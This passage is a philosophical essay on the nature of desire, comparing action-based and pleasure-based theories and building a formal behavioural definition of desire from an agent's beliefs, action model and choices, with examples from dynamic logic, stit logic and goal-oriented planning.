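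Defenders of the theory can argue, from a general account of belief, that a belief about what is good can't move anyone by itself. They can also appeal to Lewis's argument that rational people revise their motivations by different rules from their beliefs about goodness. Sinhababu defends a strong version of the view that motivation depends on desire, on which the only mental states an action requires are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. A defender of this view would have to find some desire behind Gosling's visit, such as a desire to help or to do the right thing.

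This is plausible if another person could agree that the visit was a duty, yet stay at home and feel no pull to go. Something other than the judgment would then have to explain why Gosling went. But an opponent can reply that the judgment moves people to act unless something like exhaustion or depression interferes. Both sides can describe the same behaviour, so the dispute depends partly on what else a theory of belief has to explain.

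A defender can also concede that desire requires something that judgments of duty lack, such as a disposition to feel pleasure. Gosling would then desire the walk but not the visit. The drawback is that desire is no longer only a matter of action.

### Do people always do what they most desire?

Some readers of Gosling's story will think that he must have wanted the visit more than the walk, because he was free to choose and chose the visit. The same reasoning applies to every voluntary action, so it implies that people always do what they most desire. Critics often complain that this claim is either trivial or false.

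Heathwood explains the complaint by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a desire is a disposition to try to get something, and hypothetical choices determine its strength. If someone has five options, the one they would choose is by definition the one they most want. Their next strongest desire is for the option they would choose if the first were not available. In the "genuine-attraction" sense, people desire what appeals to them and what they view with some enthusiasm.

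The claim is trivial in the behavioural sense, because no voluntary choice could be a counterexample, but it is false in the genuine-attraction sense, because the visit did not appeal to Gosling and the walk did. Wayne Davis, Melinda Vadas and G. F. Schueler have drawn much the same distinction in other terms. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* describes the broad sense as a fairly technical use among philosophers, in which a desire is a mental state that motivates. As evidence that the word has two senses, Derek Parfit notes that one friend planning a day out with another might say, "I don't want us to do what I want us to do". The friend means, without contradiction, that the two of them should do what the other person wants.

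The ambiguity can mislead people into thinking that everyone is selfish. In Heathwood's Pig Slice example, two friends both crave the last slice of pizza. One lies about being full so that the other will take it, and continues to crave it all evening without regretting the choice. This person did what they most wanted in the behavioural sense, but this does not mean they acted in their own interest, since they gave up the slice, which was what appealed to them.

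The charge is a fair criticism of the slogan, but a weaker objection to the action-based theory. Saying that Gosling desired to help his acquaintance implies more than that he made the visit; for example, it implies that he would have telephoned if the road had been closed and telephoning had seemed likely to help. If he would not have done any such thing, he may have had some other desire, such as to avoid a reproachful letter. Attributing a disposition to someone therefore implies claims about what he would do in other situations, and those claims can be false.

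A definition of desire strength can also allow exceptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one desire is stronger than another if the agent is disposed to act on it when the two conflict and all else is equal. All else is often not equal. A parent who is sleepy or in a low mood may be less disposed to act for a child's benefit without wanting the child's welfare any less, so on this definition a tired parent can fail to do what they most desire. However, anyone who uses tiredness to explain away a counterexample needs independent evidence that the parent was tired, or the claim becomes trivial again.

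The claim that a person's choices form a ranking is also substantive, because a definition can't rule out people whose choices don't. Someone who would choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea has no most desired drink among the three.

The behavioural definition captures desire only in Heathwood's behavioural sense. Choices that show an agent desires something in this sense do not show that the agent would benefit from getting it or enjoy it.

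### Desires that no action could satisfy

Other cases suggest that the action-based theory leaves out some desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who desires that pi be a rational number, and someone who desires never to have been born. Neither person can do anything to satisfy the desire, and neither seems disposed to try.

A defender can say that these are wishes and not desires. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, grants that some of them may seem too idle to be real desires, but argues that others are serious, such as a bereaved person's desire to have the dead person back. Even a desire about something remote can have what Milligan calls "borrowed seriousness". Suppose a close friend has written a paper arguing that Torter, a substance on a distant planet, is nothing but water. You want your friend to be right. If you understand the theory, you therefore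 want Torter to be water, although you can't make it so and would not otherwise care.

One could instead say that people with these desires do have the relevant dispositions. Someone who regrets being born would act to prevent it if they believed they could, much as Janet would get a mango if it were convenient. Milligan, following Galen Strawson, thinks this stretches the idea of a disposition too far. He is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body would also applaud if something arranged them into a person like him, but the pile has no disposition to applaud. The conditions that trigger a disposition therefore can't include turning a thing into an agent.

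Some changes in an agent must count, because Milligan applauds only when he comes to believe that the opera is over. But he thinks that coming to believe one could change the past is too large a change. The defender therefore needs a way to decide which changes of belief are allowed. Without one, it is unclear whether facts about what people would do with very different beliefs are facts about what they want now.

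A related problem concerns desires that action would frustrate. A parent may want a child to pass an exam without help, or a candidate may want a committee to choose them without their having to do anything. If desire involves a disposition to act, these people seem disposed to prevent what they want. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, argues that a closer look at the content of such desires removes the conflict. For example, if the parent wants the child to pass unaided, giving the child the answers would not bring that about. The parent may still be disposed to do other things, such as keeping a helpful older brother out of the room.

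Strawson's own counterexample is harder to answer in this way. He imagines creatures that can feel pleasure and displeasure but were never able to act, and he thinks they would desire the things that would please them. A paralysed person may still be disposed to try to move, but Strawson's creatures have no such disposition, and giving them one would turn them into agents.

An action-based theorist can insist that these creatures have only feelings, and that we are tempted to attribute desires to them because feelings and desires usually occur together in people. This position is consistent but hard to defend as an account of the ordinary word "desire". It is easier to defend as an account of a concept meant to explain action, since these creatures have no actions to explain.

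### Millie and the spoiled milk

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that the sophisticated theory also fails for an ordinary desire that is easy to act on. Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and wants to drink some milk. The only milk available is in the refrigerator, and she knows it is spoiled. She does not drink it, and she isn't disposed to. If wanting milk meant being disposed to do whatever she believed would lead to her drinking milk, then she would not want milk.

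Their argument is about what would satisfy her desire:

1. If Millie had a desire that drinking any milk at all would satisfy, she would be disposed to do what she believed would get her any milk at all.
2. She is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes that doing so would get her milk.
3. So she has no desire that drinking any milk at all would satisfy.
4. But she does want to drink milk. What she wants, as we ordinarily describe it, is therefore less specific than what would satisfy her.

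One objection is that Millie doesn't really want milk, and says she does only because it's a convenient way of saying she wants fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her to Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If someone points out where she lives, Brigitte has to take back what she said. Millie doesn't have to take anything back if someone points out that she wants fresh milk, because she can want milk and also want fresh milk.

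Another objection is that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her desire not to feel sick stops her. Something like this is true of Portia, who wants to buy a Porsche and would if it would not ruin her. But Portia finds the car attractive, whereas nothing about the spoiled milk appeals to Millie.

To rule out competing desires, Grant and Phillips-Brown describe Trina, whose neighbour has installed a full-size plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*. Trina wants a tree planted by the end of the day to block her view of it, but she believes that only bonsais are available, which are too small. She would not mind if someone planted one for her, and it would have no downside for her, but she makes no effort to have it done. This is because she isn't disposed to get a tree that would not serve her purpose, not because she has a competing desire.

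Grant and Phillips-Brown accept that people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, but reject the claim that people who want p are disposed to do whatever they believe will bring p about. They connect the disposition with exactly the worlds in which the desire is satisfied. Millie's desire for fresh milk does not dispose her to do whatever she believes will lead to either fresh milk or a sprained ankle, even though getting fresh milk would make that disjunction true. The action-based approach can therefore avoid a problem with logics that use a set of desired worlds, in which agents desire everything that their desires entail.

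The revised claim would be a circular definition of desire if "satisfy" could be explained only in terms of what the agent desires. An action-based theorist can avoid this by saying that the agent's dispositions to act determine which states would satisfy the desire. Given Millie's pattern of behaviour, those would be the states in which she drinks fresh milk, and "Millie wants milk" would be a true but incomplete description of her desire.

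When the behavioural definition treats a goal as a set of states, it has to follow the same rule and include only the states that would satisfy the person. If the goal is "Millie drinks milk", then leaving the spoiled milk in the refrigerator is not the choice most likely to achieve it, and the definition implies that she does not desire milk. Nora's goal should likewise exclude states in which her tea is stale or poisoned, since she may protest that she hasn't got what she wanted.

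### Rival theories of desire

Pleasure-based theories start from feelings instead of actions. On a simple version, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p, and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. By this definition, Strawson's creatures have desires, but Radio Man does not desire to turn on radios if doing so never pleases him. The theory also fits Gosling's claim that he wanted only the walk. The main difficulty is that pleasure often seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, in which case pleasure can't be the same thing as the desire.

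Carolyn Morillo defends a pleasure-based theory using neuroscience. She identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and holds that this release, together with belief, causes action. Timothy Schroeder agrees that the reward system is the common cause of many effects of desire, but argues that pleasure is just one of those effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two pieces of evidence for his view: rats without their reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the system.

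In Schroeder's own theory, the reward system produces a signal that drives a form of unconscious learning, and to desire p is to use representations of p to drive such learning. This explains how a tired parent's desire can stay equally strong while its effects on behaviour vary. But it also implies that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling anything about them or being disposed to do anything about them. Schroeder can reply that science sometimes corrects our ideas about familiar things, but many people will find it hard to accept that this creature desires anything.

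In one kind of desire that Scanlon describes, the thought of p keeps coming to mind in a favourable light, and the person's attention keeps returning to apparent reasons for p. Holistic theories combine several of these features, so that having a desire means having enough of them. On functionalist versions, an internal state with enough of the right causes and effects is a desire, while interpretationists attribute desires to the whole organism on the basis of its behaviour.

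Maria Alvarez agrees that desires are dispositions but thinks they can show themselves in more ways. As Lauria and Deonna describe her view, these include what people say and the pleasure they expect, as well as what they do. She also thinks that desires differ from ordinary physical dispositions because a desire has to show itself in some way. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, but someone who has never thought about a holiday, looked forward to one or considered taking one does not want one. On Alvarez's view, Janet can want a mango without going to the shop, because her craving is enough to show her desire.

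## The definition built from beliefs, actions and choices

A formal definition of desire in terms of choice has to combine what the agent believes, what it could do and what it does. For a single choice, the behavioural definition needs five ingredients:

- a belief distribution b, where b(s) is the agent's credence that it is in state s
- an action model T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability the agent gives to ending up in state s′ if it does a in state s
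- a set A of available actions
- a goal G, which is a set of states
- the action a* that the agent chooses from A

The belief distribution and the action model give the estimated probability of reaching the goal by each action:

P(G after a) = Σ b(s) × T(s, a, s′), summed over every state s and every s′ in G

In words, take each state the agent might be in, and multiply its credence in that state by the probability it gives to the action leading from there to the goal. Then add up the results. The agent desires G when

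P(G after a*) ≥ P(G after a), for every action a in A.

That is, the agent thinks no available action has a better chance of reaching the goal than the one it chooses. The sign ≥ allows ties, so an agent with two equally good routes to a goal can take either and still count as desiring it.

Planning programs in artificial intelligence calculate the same quantity. Domshlak and Hoffmann (2011), in *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting*, give the example of a robot and a block, each of which may be on the left or the right. Suppose the goal is to have the block on the right. The robot estimates a probability of 0.35 that the block is already there and 0.63 that the robot and the block are both on the left. If both are on the left, trying to carry the block across works with probability 0.7. Trying therefore gives the goal an estimated probability of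 0.35 + 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.791, compared with 0.35 for doing nothing.

Domshlak and Hoffmann's planner looks for a plan whose probability of success reaches a given threshold. The single attempt to carry the block meets a threshold of 0.75 but not one of 0.8. The behavioural definition has no threshold and only compares the options with each other.

### Nora's estimates and the true probabilities

Nora thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the tea is in the kitchen and a 0.3 probability that it is in the office. She also thinks that going to the right room gets her tea nine times in ten. The table shows her estimate of the probability that each action gets her tea, and the true probability if the tea is in the office.

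| Action | Nora's estimate | True probability if the tea is in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.63 | 0 |
| Go to the office | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Stay put | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

If Nora goes to the kitchen, she chooses the action with the highest estimate, so the definition implies that she desires tea. If she stays put or goes to the office, it implies that she does not.

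Using the true probabilities would give the wrong answer when the tea is in the office. Going to the kitchen would then be no better than staying put, so Nora would not count as wanting tea while she was looking for it. A colleague with the same beliefs who went to the office for a pen would count as wanting tea, despite thinking the tea was probably somewhere else.

The action model has to be the agent's own for the same reason. Suppose the tea is in the kitchen but the kettle broke this morning. Nora's trip to the kitchen cannot succeed, but she does not know this, so her choice shows what she wants just as well as it would if the kettle worked.

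### Writing the condition in dynamic logic

In dynamic logic, ⟨a⟩G means that at least one way of carrying out action a leads to G. We can connect this formula with Nora's estimates by having each state record both where the tea is and whether a mishap will occur. Every action then has a definite result in each state, and Nora is uncertain only about which state she is in.

| State | Nora's credence | ⟨kitchen⟩tea | ⟨office⟩tea |
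|---|---|---|---|
| Tea in the kitchen, no mishap | 0.63 | true | false |
| Tea in the kitchen, mishap | 0.07 | false | false |
| Tea in the office, no mishap | 0.27 | false | true |
| Tea in the office, mishap | 0.03 | false | false |

Her estimated probability of getting tea by going to the kitchen is now her credence that ⟨kitchen⟩tea is true, which is 0.63. If Pr is the agent's credence, the condition on the chosen action a* becomes Pr(⟨a*⟩G) ≥ Pr(⟨a⟩G) for every action a in A.

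Using [a]G instead would give the wrong result in some cases, because that formula is true whenever the agent cannot carry out a. Suppose Nora thinks there is an even chance that the office is locked, whatever the state of the tea. The formula [office]tea is automatically true in the locked states, so her credence in it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.635, slightly higher than the kitchen's 0.63. A definition using [a]G would therefore require her to head for the office if she wants tea, partly because the door may be locked. The formula ⟨office⟩tea is false in the locked states, so her credence in it is 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135.

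Several logics add probabilities to formulas of this kind, but these are not always the agent's own estimates. In *Towards a Coalgebraic Interpretation of Propositional Dynamic Logic* (2011), a formula can express that running a program reaches a state where p holds with probability at least q. *A Specification Logic for Programs in the Probabilistic Guarded Command Language* (2022) has a similar operator for a lower bound on the probability of p after a program. Both operators depend on how the program actually behaves from the current state. If the tea is in the office, the trip to the kitchen gets a probability of 0 whatever Nora believes, so this is the wrong probability for judging what she wants.

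In *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic*, Logan (2026) attaches the probabilities to an agent's beliefs instead. The formula Pr([a]p) ≥ q means that the agent has a credence of at least q that p will hold after a. The logic models someone checking a program and unsure how it behaves, so all the uncertainty is about what programs do. A formula that mentions no program gets a credence of 0 or 1. Nora therefore cannot have a credence of 0.7 that the tea is in the kitchen, though she can be unsure what going there would lead to.

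Logan's formulas also compare credences only with fixed numbers, but the definition requires comparing the credence for one action with the credence for another. One can still express this comparison, but it takes an infinite list of conditions, one for every fraction q between 0 and 1: if the credence for the rejected action is at least q, then so is the credence for the chosen one.

The situation calculus is another formalism for actions and their effects. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque used it in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* to model how an agent's degrees of belief change as it acts with unreliable sensors and actions. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) uses a related logic, in which B(p : r) means "p is believed with probability r" and [a]p means "p holds after action a". The order of the two operators matters. B([kitchen]tea : 0.63)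 describes Nora's estimate before she goes to the kitchen, and [kitchen]B(tea : 0.63) describes what she will believe once she has been there, when she will probably know whether she has any tea. The behavioural definition uses the estimate before the action, because that is the one she has when she chooses.

Even with the right probabilities, dynamic logic cannot express which action the agent chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its operator for choice between programs, ∪, makes [a ∪ b]p true exactly when [a]p and [b]p are both true, so the formula is equally true of an agent who does a and one who does b. The definition of desire therefore needs an extra symbol, such as chosen(a), for the action the agent takes. "The agent desires G" can then be short for "for some a in A, chosen(a), and Pr(⟨a⟩G) ≥ Pr(⟨b⟩G) for every b in A".

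Some logics of agency contain most of these parts and still treat desire as primitive. Schmidt and Tishkovsky, in *A Decidable Dynamic Logic for Agents with Motivational Attitudes*, extend dynamic logic with a symbol for the actions an agent is committed to performing. This is close to chosen(a), although a commitment may be to act later. Their operator for wishes has its own relation between states, with no link to these commitments. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013) adds probabilities to a BDI logic and illustrates it with Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who can stand for his seat again, stand for the Senate or retire. Phil believes that retiring is an option, but the modeller leaves it out of his goal worlds. The modeller specifies these worlds separately, and the probabilities do not determine them.

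### Broersen's definition of attempt

In stit logic, named after the phrase "sees to it that", a formula is true or false relative to a state and a history, which is one complete course of events through that state. The history determines what every agent chooses in that state. "The agent sees to it that p" is true when the agent's present choice guarantees p in the next state, whatever anyone else does.

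Broersen objects that this assumes every choice succeeds. In his example, someone chooses to open a door in the belief that nobody is holding it shut from the other side. Somebody is, and the door stays closed. The person was not mistaken about their own choice, only about someone else's. Broersen therefore adds the agent's beliefs about what the others are choosing at the same moment, and he allows one of the "others" to be nature. He builds up the definition of an attempt in four steps:

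1. The agent has a credence for each choice that each other agent could be making. Its credences for any one agent's choices add up to 1.
2. Everyone's choices together determine a single next state. The agent's credence in that state, given its own choice, is the product of its credences in the other agents' choices.
3. The agent's chance of success in bringing about p is the sum of these credences over all the next states that its choice allows and in which p is true.
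4. The agent attempts p when none of its alternatives has a higher chance of success than its actual choice, and at least one alternative has a lower chance.

Broersen (2014), in *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, gives an example in which an agent believes that another agent is making one of three choices, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first agent chooses left, p comes about if the other agent makes the second or third choice, so the chance of success is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If it chooses right, p comes about only if the other agent makes the second choice, so the chance is 0.3. Only choosing left is therefore an attempt at p. The attempt fails if the other agent makes the first choice, which is the most likely one.

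Nora's case fits this model if we imagine that a housemate is now choosing where to put the tea, while nature chooses whether there will be a mishap. We have to imagine the tea being put away now because Broersen's agents assign probabilities to what others are choosing, but not to which state they are already in. The product for "kitchen" and "no mishap" is still 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

An attempt can have a very small chance of success. Someone who buys a lottery ticket is attempting to win the jackpot, because not buying one gives no chance of winning. Broersen also explains why a definition should not count every choice with some chance of bringing about p as an attempt at p. A choice with a 0.4 chance of bringing about p has a 0.6 chance of bringing about not-p, so the agent would be attempting both.

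The requirement that at least one alternative has a lower chance excludes outcomes the agent thinks they cannot affect. If Nora thinks the sun will rise tomorrow whatever she does, all her choices give sunrise the same chance. Each is the best available, but none is an attempt to make the sun rise. The requirement also ensures that nobody attempts both p and not-p. A choice that gives p its highest chance gives not-p its lowest. It could also give not-p its highest chance only if every alternative gave not-p the same chance, which the requirement rules out.

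The five-part definition at the start of this discussion of choice lacks Broersen's requirement, so under it Nora desires the sunrise. Adding the requirement would easily fix this.

Broersen describes an attempt as a choice with a higher chance of success than the other choices, but his formula also allows ties for the highest. The formula is the better basis for a definition of desire. If Nora thought the tea was equally likely to be in either room, each trip would have a 0.45 chance of success. Under the stricter wording, neither trip would count as an attempt to get tea.

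Three of his assumptions about belief restrict how far the definition can apply:

- Agents must give some probability to every choice that another agent really could make. The person at the door can think it very unlikely that someone is holding it, but cannot be certain that nobody is. As a result, agents are certain of success only when success is guaranteed. A definition of desire should also cover people who are certain and wrong.
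- Taking the product treats the other agents' choices as independent. Suppose that two people may be holding the door, each with probability 0.5, and the agent knows that they always act together. The chance that neither is holding it is 0.5, but the product gives 0.25.
- Agents are certain of their own choice, whichever one it is. Broersen defends this as part of having free will, since people do not regard what they are choosing as a matter of chance.

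The general definition with b and T doesn't need the first two assumptions, because a belief distribution over whole states can include certainty and can represent people who act together.

Broersen defines attempts, and does not propose this as a definition of desire. An agent might pick an action that it thinks has at least a 0.8 chance of bringing about p when it could have picked one with a much lower chance. An observer may then guess that the agent prefers p, but Broersen thinks it would be "jumping to conclusions" to deduce that p is its aim.

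### Which actions are available?

What counts as an attempt, like what counts as a desire under this definition, depends on which alternatives we compare. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) adapt an example from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist has to decide whether to give a patient anaesthetics before urgent surgery. The anaesthetics are deadly if the patient has eaten recently. The chart wrongly indicates an empty stomach, so the anaesthetist gives them, and the patient dies.

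Their model gives a value of 1 to anaesthetising a patient who has not eaten, −1 to anaesthetising one who has, and 0 to refusing. If the anaesthetist's credence that the patient has not eaten is p, the expected value of going ahead is p − (1 − p), which is better than refusing whenever p is above one half. Given what she believes, she ought to go ahead, although refusing would in fact have been better. The behavioural definition is the special case in which every state in the goal has value 1 and every other state has value 0, so the expected value of an action is the estimated probability that it reaches the goal.

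If we used true probabilities to judge what the anaesthetist wanted, we would conclude that she wanted the patient to die, because going ahead was certain to kill the patient and refusing was not. Using her estimates avoids this only if she is certain that the patient has not eaten. In the model she is not quite certain, so she thinks that going ahead has a small chance of killing the patient and that refusing has none. If these are her only options, giving the anaesthetics is still the one she thinks more likely to cause death, so the definition still implies that she wants the patient to die.

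But she could also deliberately give a massive overdose, which would be much more likely to kill the patient. If we include that option, giving the normal dose no longer has the highest estimated probability of causing death, and the unwelcome conclusion no longer follows. The same reasoning applies to Broersen's example of a man who drinks ten beers and then drives home very carefully. Driving home carefully is the choice most likely to lead to his hitting someone if his only alternative is to stay where he is, but not if he could also drive recklessly.

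This suggests that A should include everything the agent believes it could do, not only the options it takes seriously, since the anaesthetist never considers an overdose. But a longer list makes it harder for an ordinary choice to maximise the chance of its goal. Nora could improve her chance of getting tea by going to the kitchen and also phoning ten friends to ask them to bring some. If phoning them is in A, then only going to the kitchen does not maximise her chance of getting tea, and the definition implies that she does not desire it. A modeller who keeps the list short so that Nora counts as desiring tea risks also counting the anaesthetist as desiring to kill.

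How finely we divide up the actions matters for the same reason. Broersen regards it as an advantage of stit logic that the modeller can treat the whole drive home as one choice, whereas dynamic logic requires committing to a bottom level of description. This freedom is a problem for the definition of desire, because the definition can give different answers depending on how the actions are divided. "Drive home" may be the most dangerous option on a coarse list, but if a finer list separates careful from reckless driving, driving home carefully is no longer the most dangerous option.

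### From one choice to a policy

Comparing single actions also gives the wrong result when an action is useful only as preparation for another. If Domshlak and Hoffmann's robot and its block both start on the left, an attempt to carry the block to the right has a 0.2 probability of leaving the block behind while the robot moves. The robot cannot observe what has happened. After one attempt, the estimated probability that the block is on the right is 0.791. Trying again at once raises it to about 0.835. Going back to the left without carrying anything leaves it at 0.791, so by the one-choice definition a robot that goes back does not desire the goal. But if the robot goes back and then tries again, the probability rises to about 0.937, because the new attempt can move the block if the first one left it behind. Making two further attempts without going back raises it to only about 0.84.

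The natural repair is to compare whole policies, as the test for intention by Cano Córdoba and colleagues does. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define the goal-probability function of a policy π. For each state s, it gives the probability Pπ(s) that an agent following π from s ever reaches the goal. An agent that does not know its state can average this over its beliefs, which gives

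P(G under π) = Σ b(s) × Pπ(s), summed over every state s.

In the policy version of the definition, the agent desires G when its policy gives G at least as high an estimated probability as any other policy it could follow with the information it has. These probabilities again come from the agent's own action model.

It can be hard to find the estimate for a policy, even with estimates for its parts. In one of Logan's examples, Anne is studying a program that, like a policy, runs one part under some conditions and another part under others. She is 60% confident that each part does its job. From this she can conclude only that there is at least a 20% chance that both do, because the possibilities in which one part works may overlap very little with those in which the other does. An agent with a complete belief distribution does not have this problem, because the distribution includes the probability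 that both parts work.

The policy version can also give a different answer from the one-choice version in simple cases. Suppose Nora has time to visit both rooms, and a mishap in the room with the tea would end her chances. If she goes to the kitchen first and tries the office only if the kitchen has no tea, her chance of getting tea is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.9. If she starts with the office, it is also 0.9, so she can go to the less likely room first and still count as desiring tea. If there were any chance she would have to stop after one room, she would need to start with the kitchen.

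Delay creates a further problem. If the tea will stay where it is indefinitely, Nora can wait a minute and still follow her plan, so her best attainable chance is still 0.9. The same is true after each further minute. An agent who waits forever therefore never reduces her best attainable chance, but has no chance of getting tea. The definition has to use the probability that the agent's actual policy reaches the goal, which for this agent is 0, rather than the best probability still attainable after each step.

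A version of this problem arises in algorithms. A standard way to find the best policy is to give each state a provisional value, then repeatedly reset it to the best value the agent can expect after one action. If the agent can stay in a state or go round in a loop, a value that is too high can persist because each reset is based on that same value. Kolobov and colleagues point out that this can make the process settle on wrong values in problems about maximising the probability of reaching a goal. Their method looks for such traps and removes them before continuing.

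A policy can also maximise from one starting state without maximising from every state. Kolobov and colleagues distinguish a policy that covers the states an agent can reach from its starting state from one that covers every state. If Nora's policy never takes her to the roof, the action it assigns there doesn't affect her chance of getting tea today, but it does matter if the definition requires her to maximise in every state. Kolobov and colleagues use the term "dead ends" for states from which no policy can reach the goal. Dead ends don't restrict her choices either way, because every action in them has a probability of 0 of reaching the goal.

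Maximising probability means ignoring costs. Kolobov and colleagues think this is appropriate for people climbing Mount Everest, who treat their own death as infinitely costly, and they use expense only to choose between equally safe policies. They treat a trip to a concert differently, because someone might sensibly take an ordinary flight with a risky connection even though a private jet would be more likely to get them there on time. If the jet is available, the policy version implies that this person does not desire to be at the concert.

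### Once, in every state, or whatever the agent believed

The behavioural definition therefore has weaker and stronger versions. It can require an agent to maximise the estimated probability of the goal once, to do so in every state, or to be disposed to do so even if its beliefs were different. Three agents who share Nora's beliefs about the tea and now set off for the kitchen show how an agent can satisfy one version but not another.

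Omar is going to the kitchen for a biscuit. A delivery robot is following a table, which an engineer worked out in advance, of the best movements for getting tea in every situation that can arise in the building. Nora wants tea.

| | Maximises the chance of tea now | Maximises it in every state | Would maximise it with different beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | yes | no | no |
| Delivery robot | yes | yes | no |
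| Nora | yes | yes | yes |

The one-choice version implies that all three desire tea, because each takes the action they think most likely to lead to it. It also applies only when the agent is choosing, so it does not attribute a desire for tea to Nora when she is asleep or has no choice to make, although people ordinarily keep their desires while they sleep.

Requiring the agent to maximise in every state excludes Omar. If he finds biscuits but no tea in the kitchen, he stays there, while Nora and the robot go on to the office. This version also covers states that never occur, so someone could fail it because of what they would have done if the kitchen had been empty.

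The robot passes because its table covers every situation in the building as it is now. Suppose the robot keeps its beliefs in a separate component that has no influence on the table. It comes to believe that builders have changed the corridor to the kitchen so that it now leads outside, through a door that locks behind anyone who uses it. By the robot's own estimate, going down the corridor now gives it no chance of getting tea, but it goes anyway. Nora would look for another route.

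The counterfactual version uses the same formula as before, but requires that for every belief distribution and action model within some range, the agent would choose an action with the highest probability of reaching G, as calculated from those beliefs. If the range contains only the agent's actual beliefs at the moment of choice, this is the one-choice version. As the range grows, it comes closer to the action-based theory of desire. The difference between the counterfactual version and maximising in every state can be partly a matter of how the definitions are written, since a policy may take the agent's beliefs as its input. But a policy for a fixed Markov decision process assumes one model of what actions do, while the counterfactual version allows that model to vary.

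*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar idea to define agents in general. Roughly, an agent is something that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Nora fits this definition, but the robot with its fixed table does not. The definition concerns agency rather than the desire for a particular goal, and it varies the actual effects of actions rather than the agent's beliefs about them. Those effects can change without the agent's beliefs changing. For example, Nora would still walk down the altered corridor if nobody had told her about the building work.

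The counterfactual version gives the best account of the three agents, but it has to specify which beliefs the range includes. Very remote beliefs raise Milligan's worry about whether a person who held them would tell us anything about what the actual person wants. Some nearer beliefs also cause trouble. If Nora came to believe that tea was ruining her health, she might stop looking for it, but this should not show that she doesn't want it now, since the new belief would probably change what she wants. The range therefore has to exclude changes of belief that would also change the desire, but a definition of desire cannot simply use the notion of desire to pick them out.

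## Trivial goals, competing goals and degrees of desire

Without Broersen's requirement that at least one alternative has a lower chance of success, the definition implies that Nora desires the sunrise. It also implies that she desires to have tea or not have it, and that she desires to have tea and not have it at the same time. The first has a probability of 1 whatever she does and the second has a probability of 0, so no alternative would make either more probable.

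The requirement excludes these goals by adding a second condition on the chosen action a*:

P(G after a*) > P(G after b), for at least one action b in A.

A certainty or an impossibility can never meet this non-triviality condition, because its probability is the same after every action. Broersen compares the condition to the side condition in the "deliberative" operators of stit logic. These count an agent as seeing to something only if the agent's choice guarantees it and the agent could have made a choice that did not.

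*A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) has the same problem in a logic without actions or probabilities. Its agent ranks worlds, and it desires p when a world where p is true is always at least as good as an otherwise identical world where p is false. A logical truth is true in every world and a contradiction is true in none, so there are no such pairs to compare, and the agent counts as desiring both. The paper's "strict desire" excludes both by also requiring at least one pair in which the world with p is better.

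A drawback of the condition is that an agent with only one available action desires nothing, and that Nora can't desire good weather because she thinks nothing she does will affect it.

With the condition, nobody can desire both G and not-G in a single choice, just as nobody can attempt both in Broersen's logic. But Nora can still desire two goals that exclude each other without being exact opposites.

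### Desires that do not combine

Suppose two cafés are giving away samples. The corner café tosses a coin to decide whether each customer gets tea or cake. The station café gives both to four customers in ten and nothing to the rest.

| | Tea | Cake | Tea and cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner café | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go to the station café | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If Nora goes to the corner café, she maximises the probability of tea and the probability of cake, but not the probability of having both. She therefore desires tea and desires cake, but does not desire having both. This improves on the logics with a single set of desired worlds, in which desires always combine.

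If she goes to the station café instead, the definition implies that she desires tea and cake together but neither separately. It even implies that she desires to have no tea, because the probability that she gets no tea is 0.6 at the station café and only 0.5 at the corner café. This is much harder to accept, since someone who wants tea and cake presumably doesn't want to go without tea.

It can be reasonable to want a combination without wanting its parts. Doyle and colleagues give an abstract ranking with this result, which can be illustrated with a pair of shoes. Having both shoes is best, having neither is next, and having only one is worst because it takes up space. Someone with this ranking desires the pair but neither shoe on its own, since a left shoe is worth having only with the right one.

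In their logic, however, desires for two unrelated things combine. If tea never makes things worse, with or without cake, and the same is true of cake, with or without tea, then having both is at least as good as having one or neither. Under the behavioural definition, desires don't always combine this way, because they depend on the chances on offer as well as on how Nora ranks the outcomes. She might like having both best and still prefer the corner café, where she is certain to get one treat, to the station café, where she has a smaller chance of getting two.

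Desires also combine under the behavioural definition when the agent is certain of success. If Nora believes that going to a third café guarantees her tea and guarantees her cake, she also believes that it guarantees both. Broersen has a corresponding axiom for what an agent ensures, as well as the converse axiom, that an agent who ensures two things ensures each of them. The converse fails for desire even under certainty, because of the non-triviality condition. If a colleague is bringing Nora cake whatever she does, going to fetch tea can count as desiring tea and cake together, but not as desiring cake.

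### Consequences and side effects

Van Linder and colleagues' agent wanted to be painted green, so in their logic it also desired to be either painted green or crushed under a steamroller. The behavioural definition does not have to imply this. Suppose the agent can either go to a painter who finishes the job half the time or lie down in front of a steamroller.

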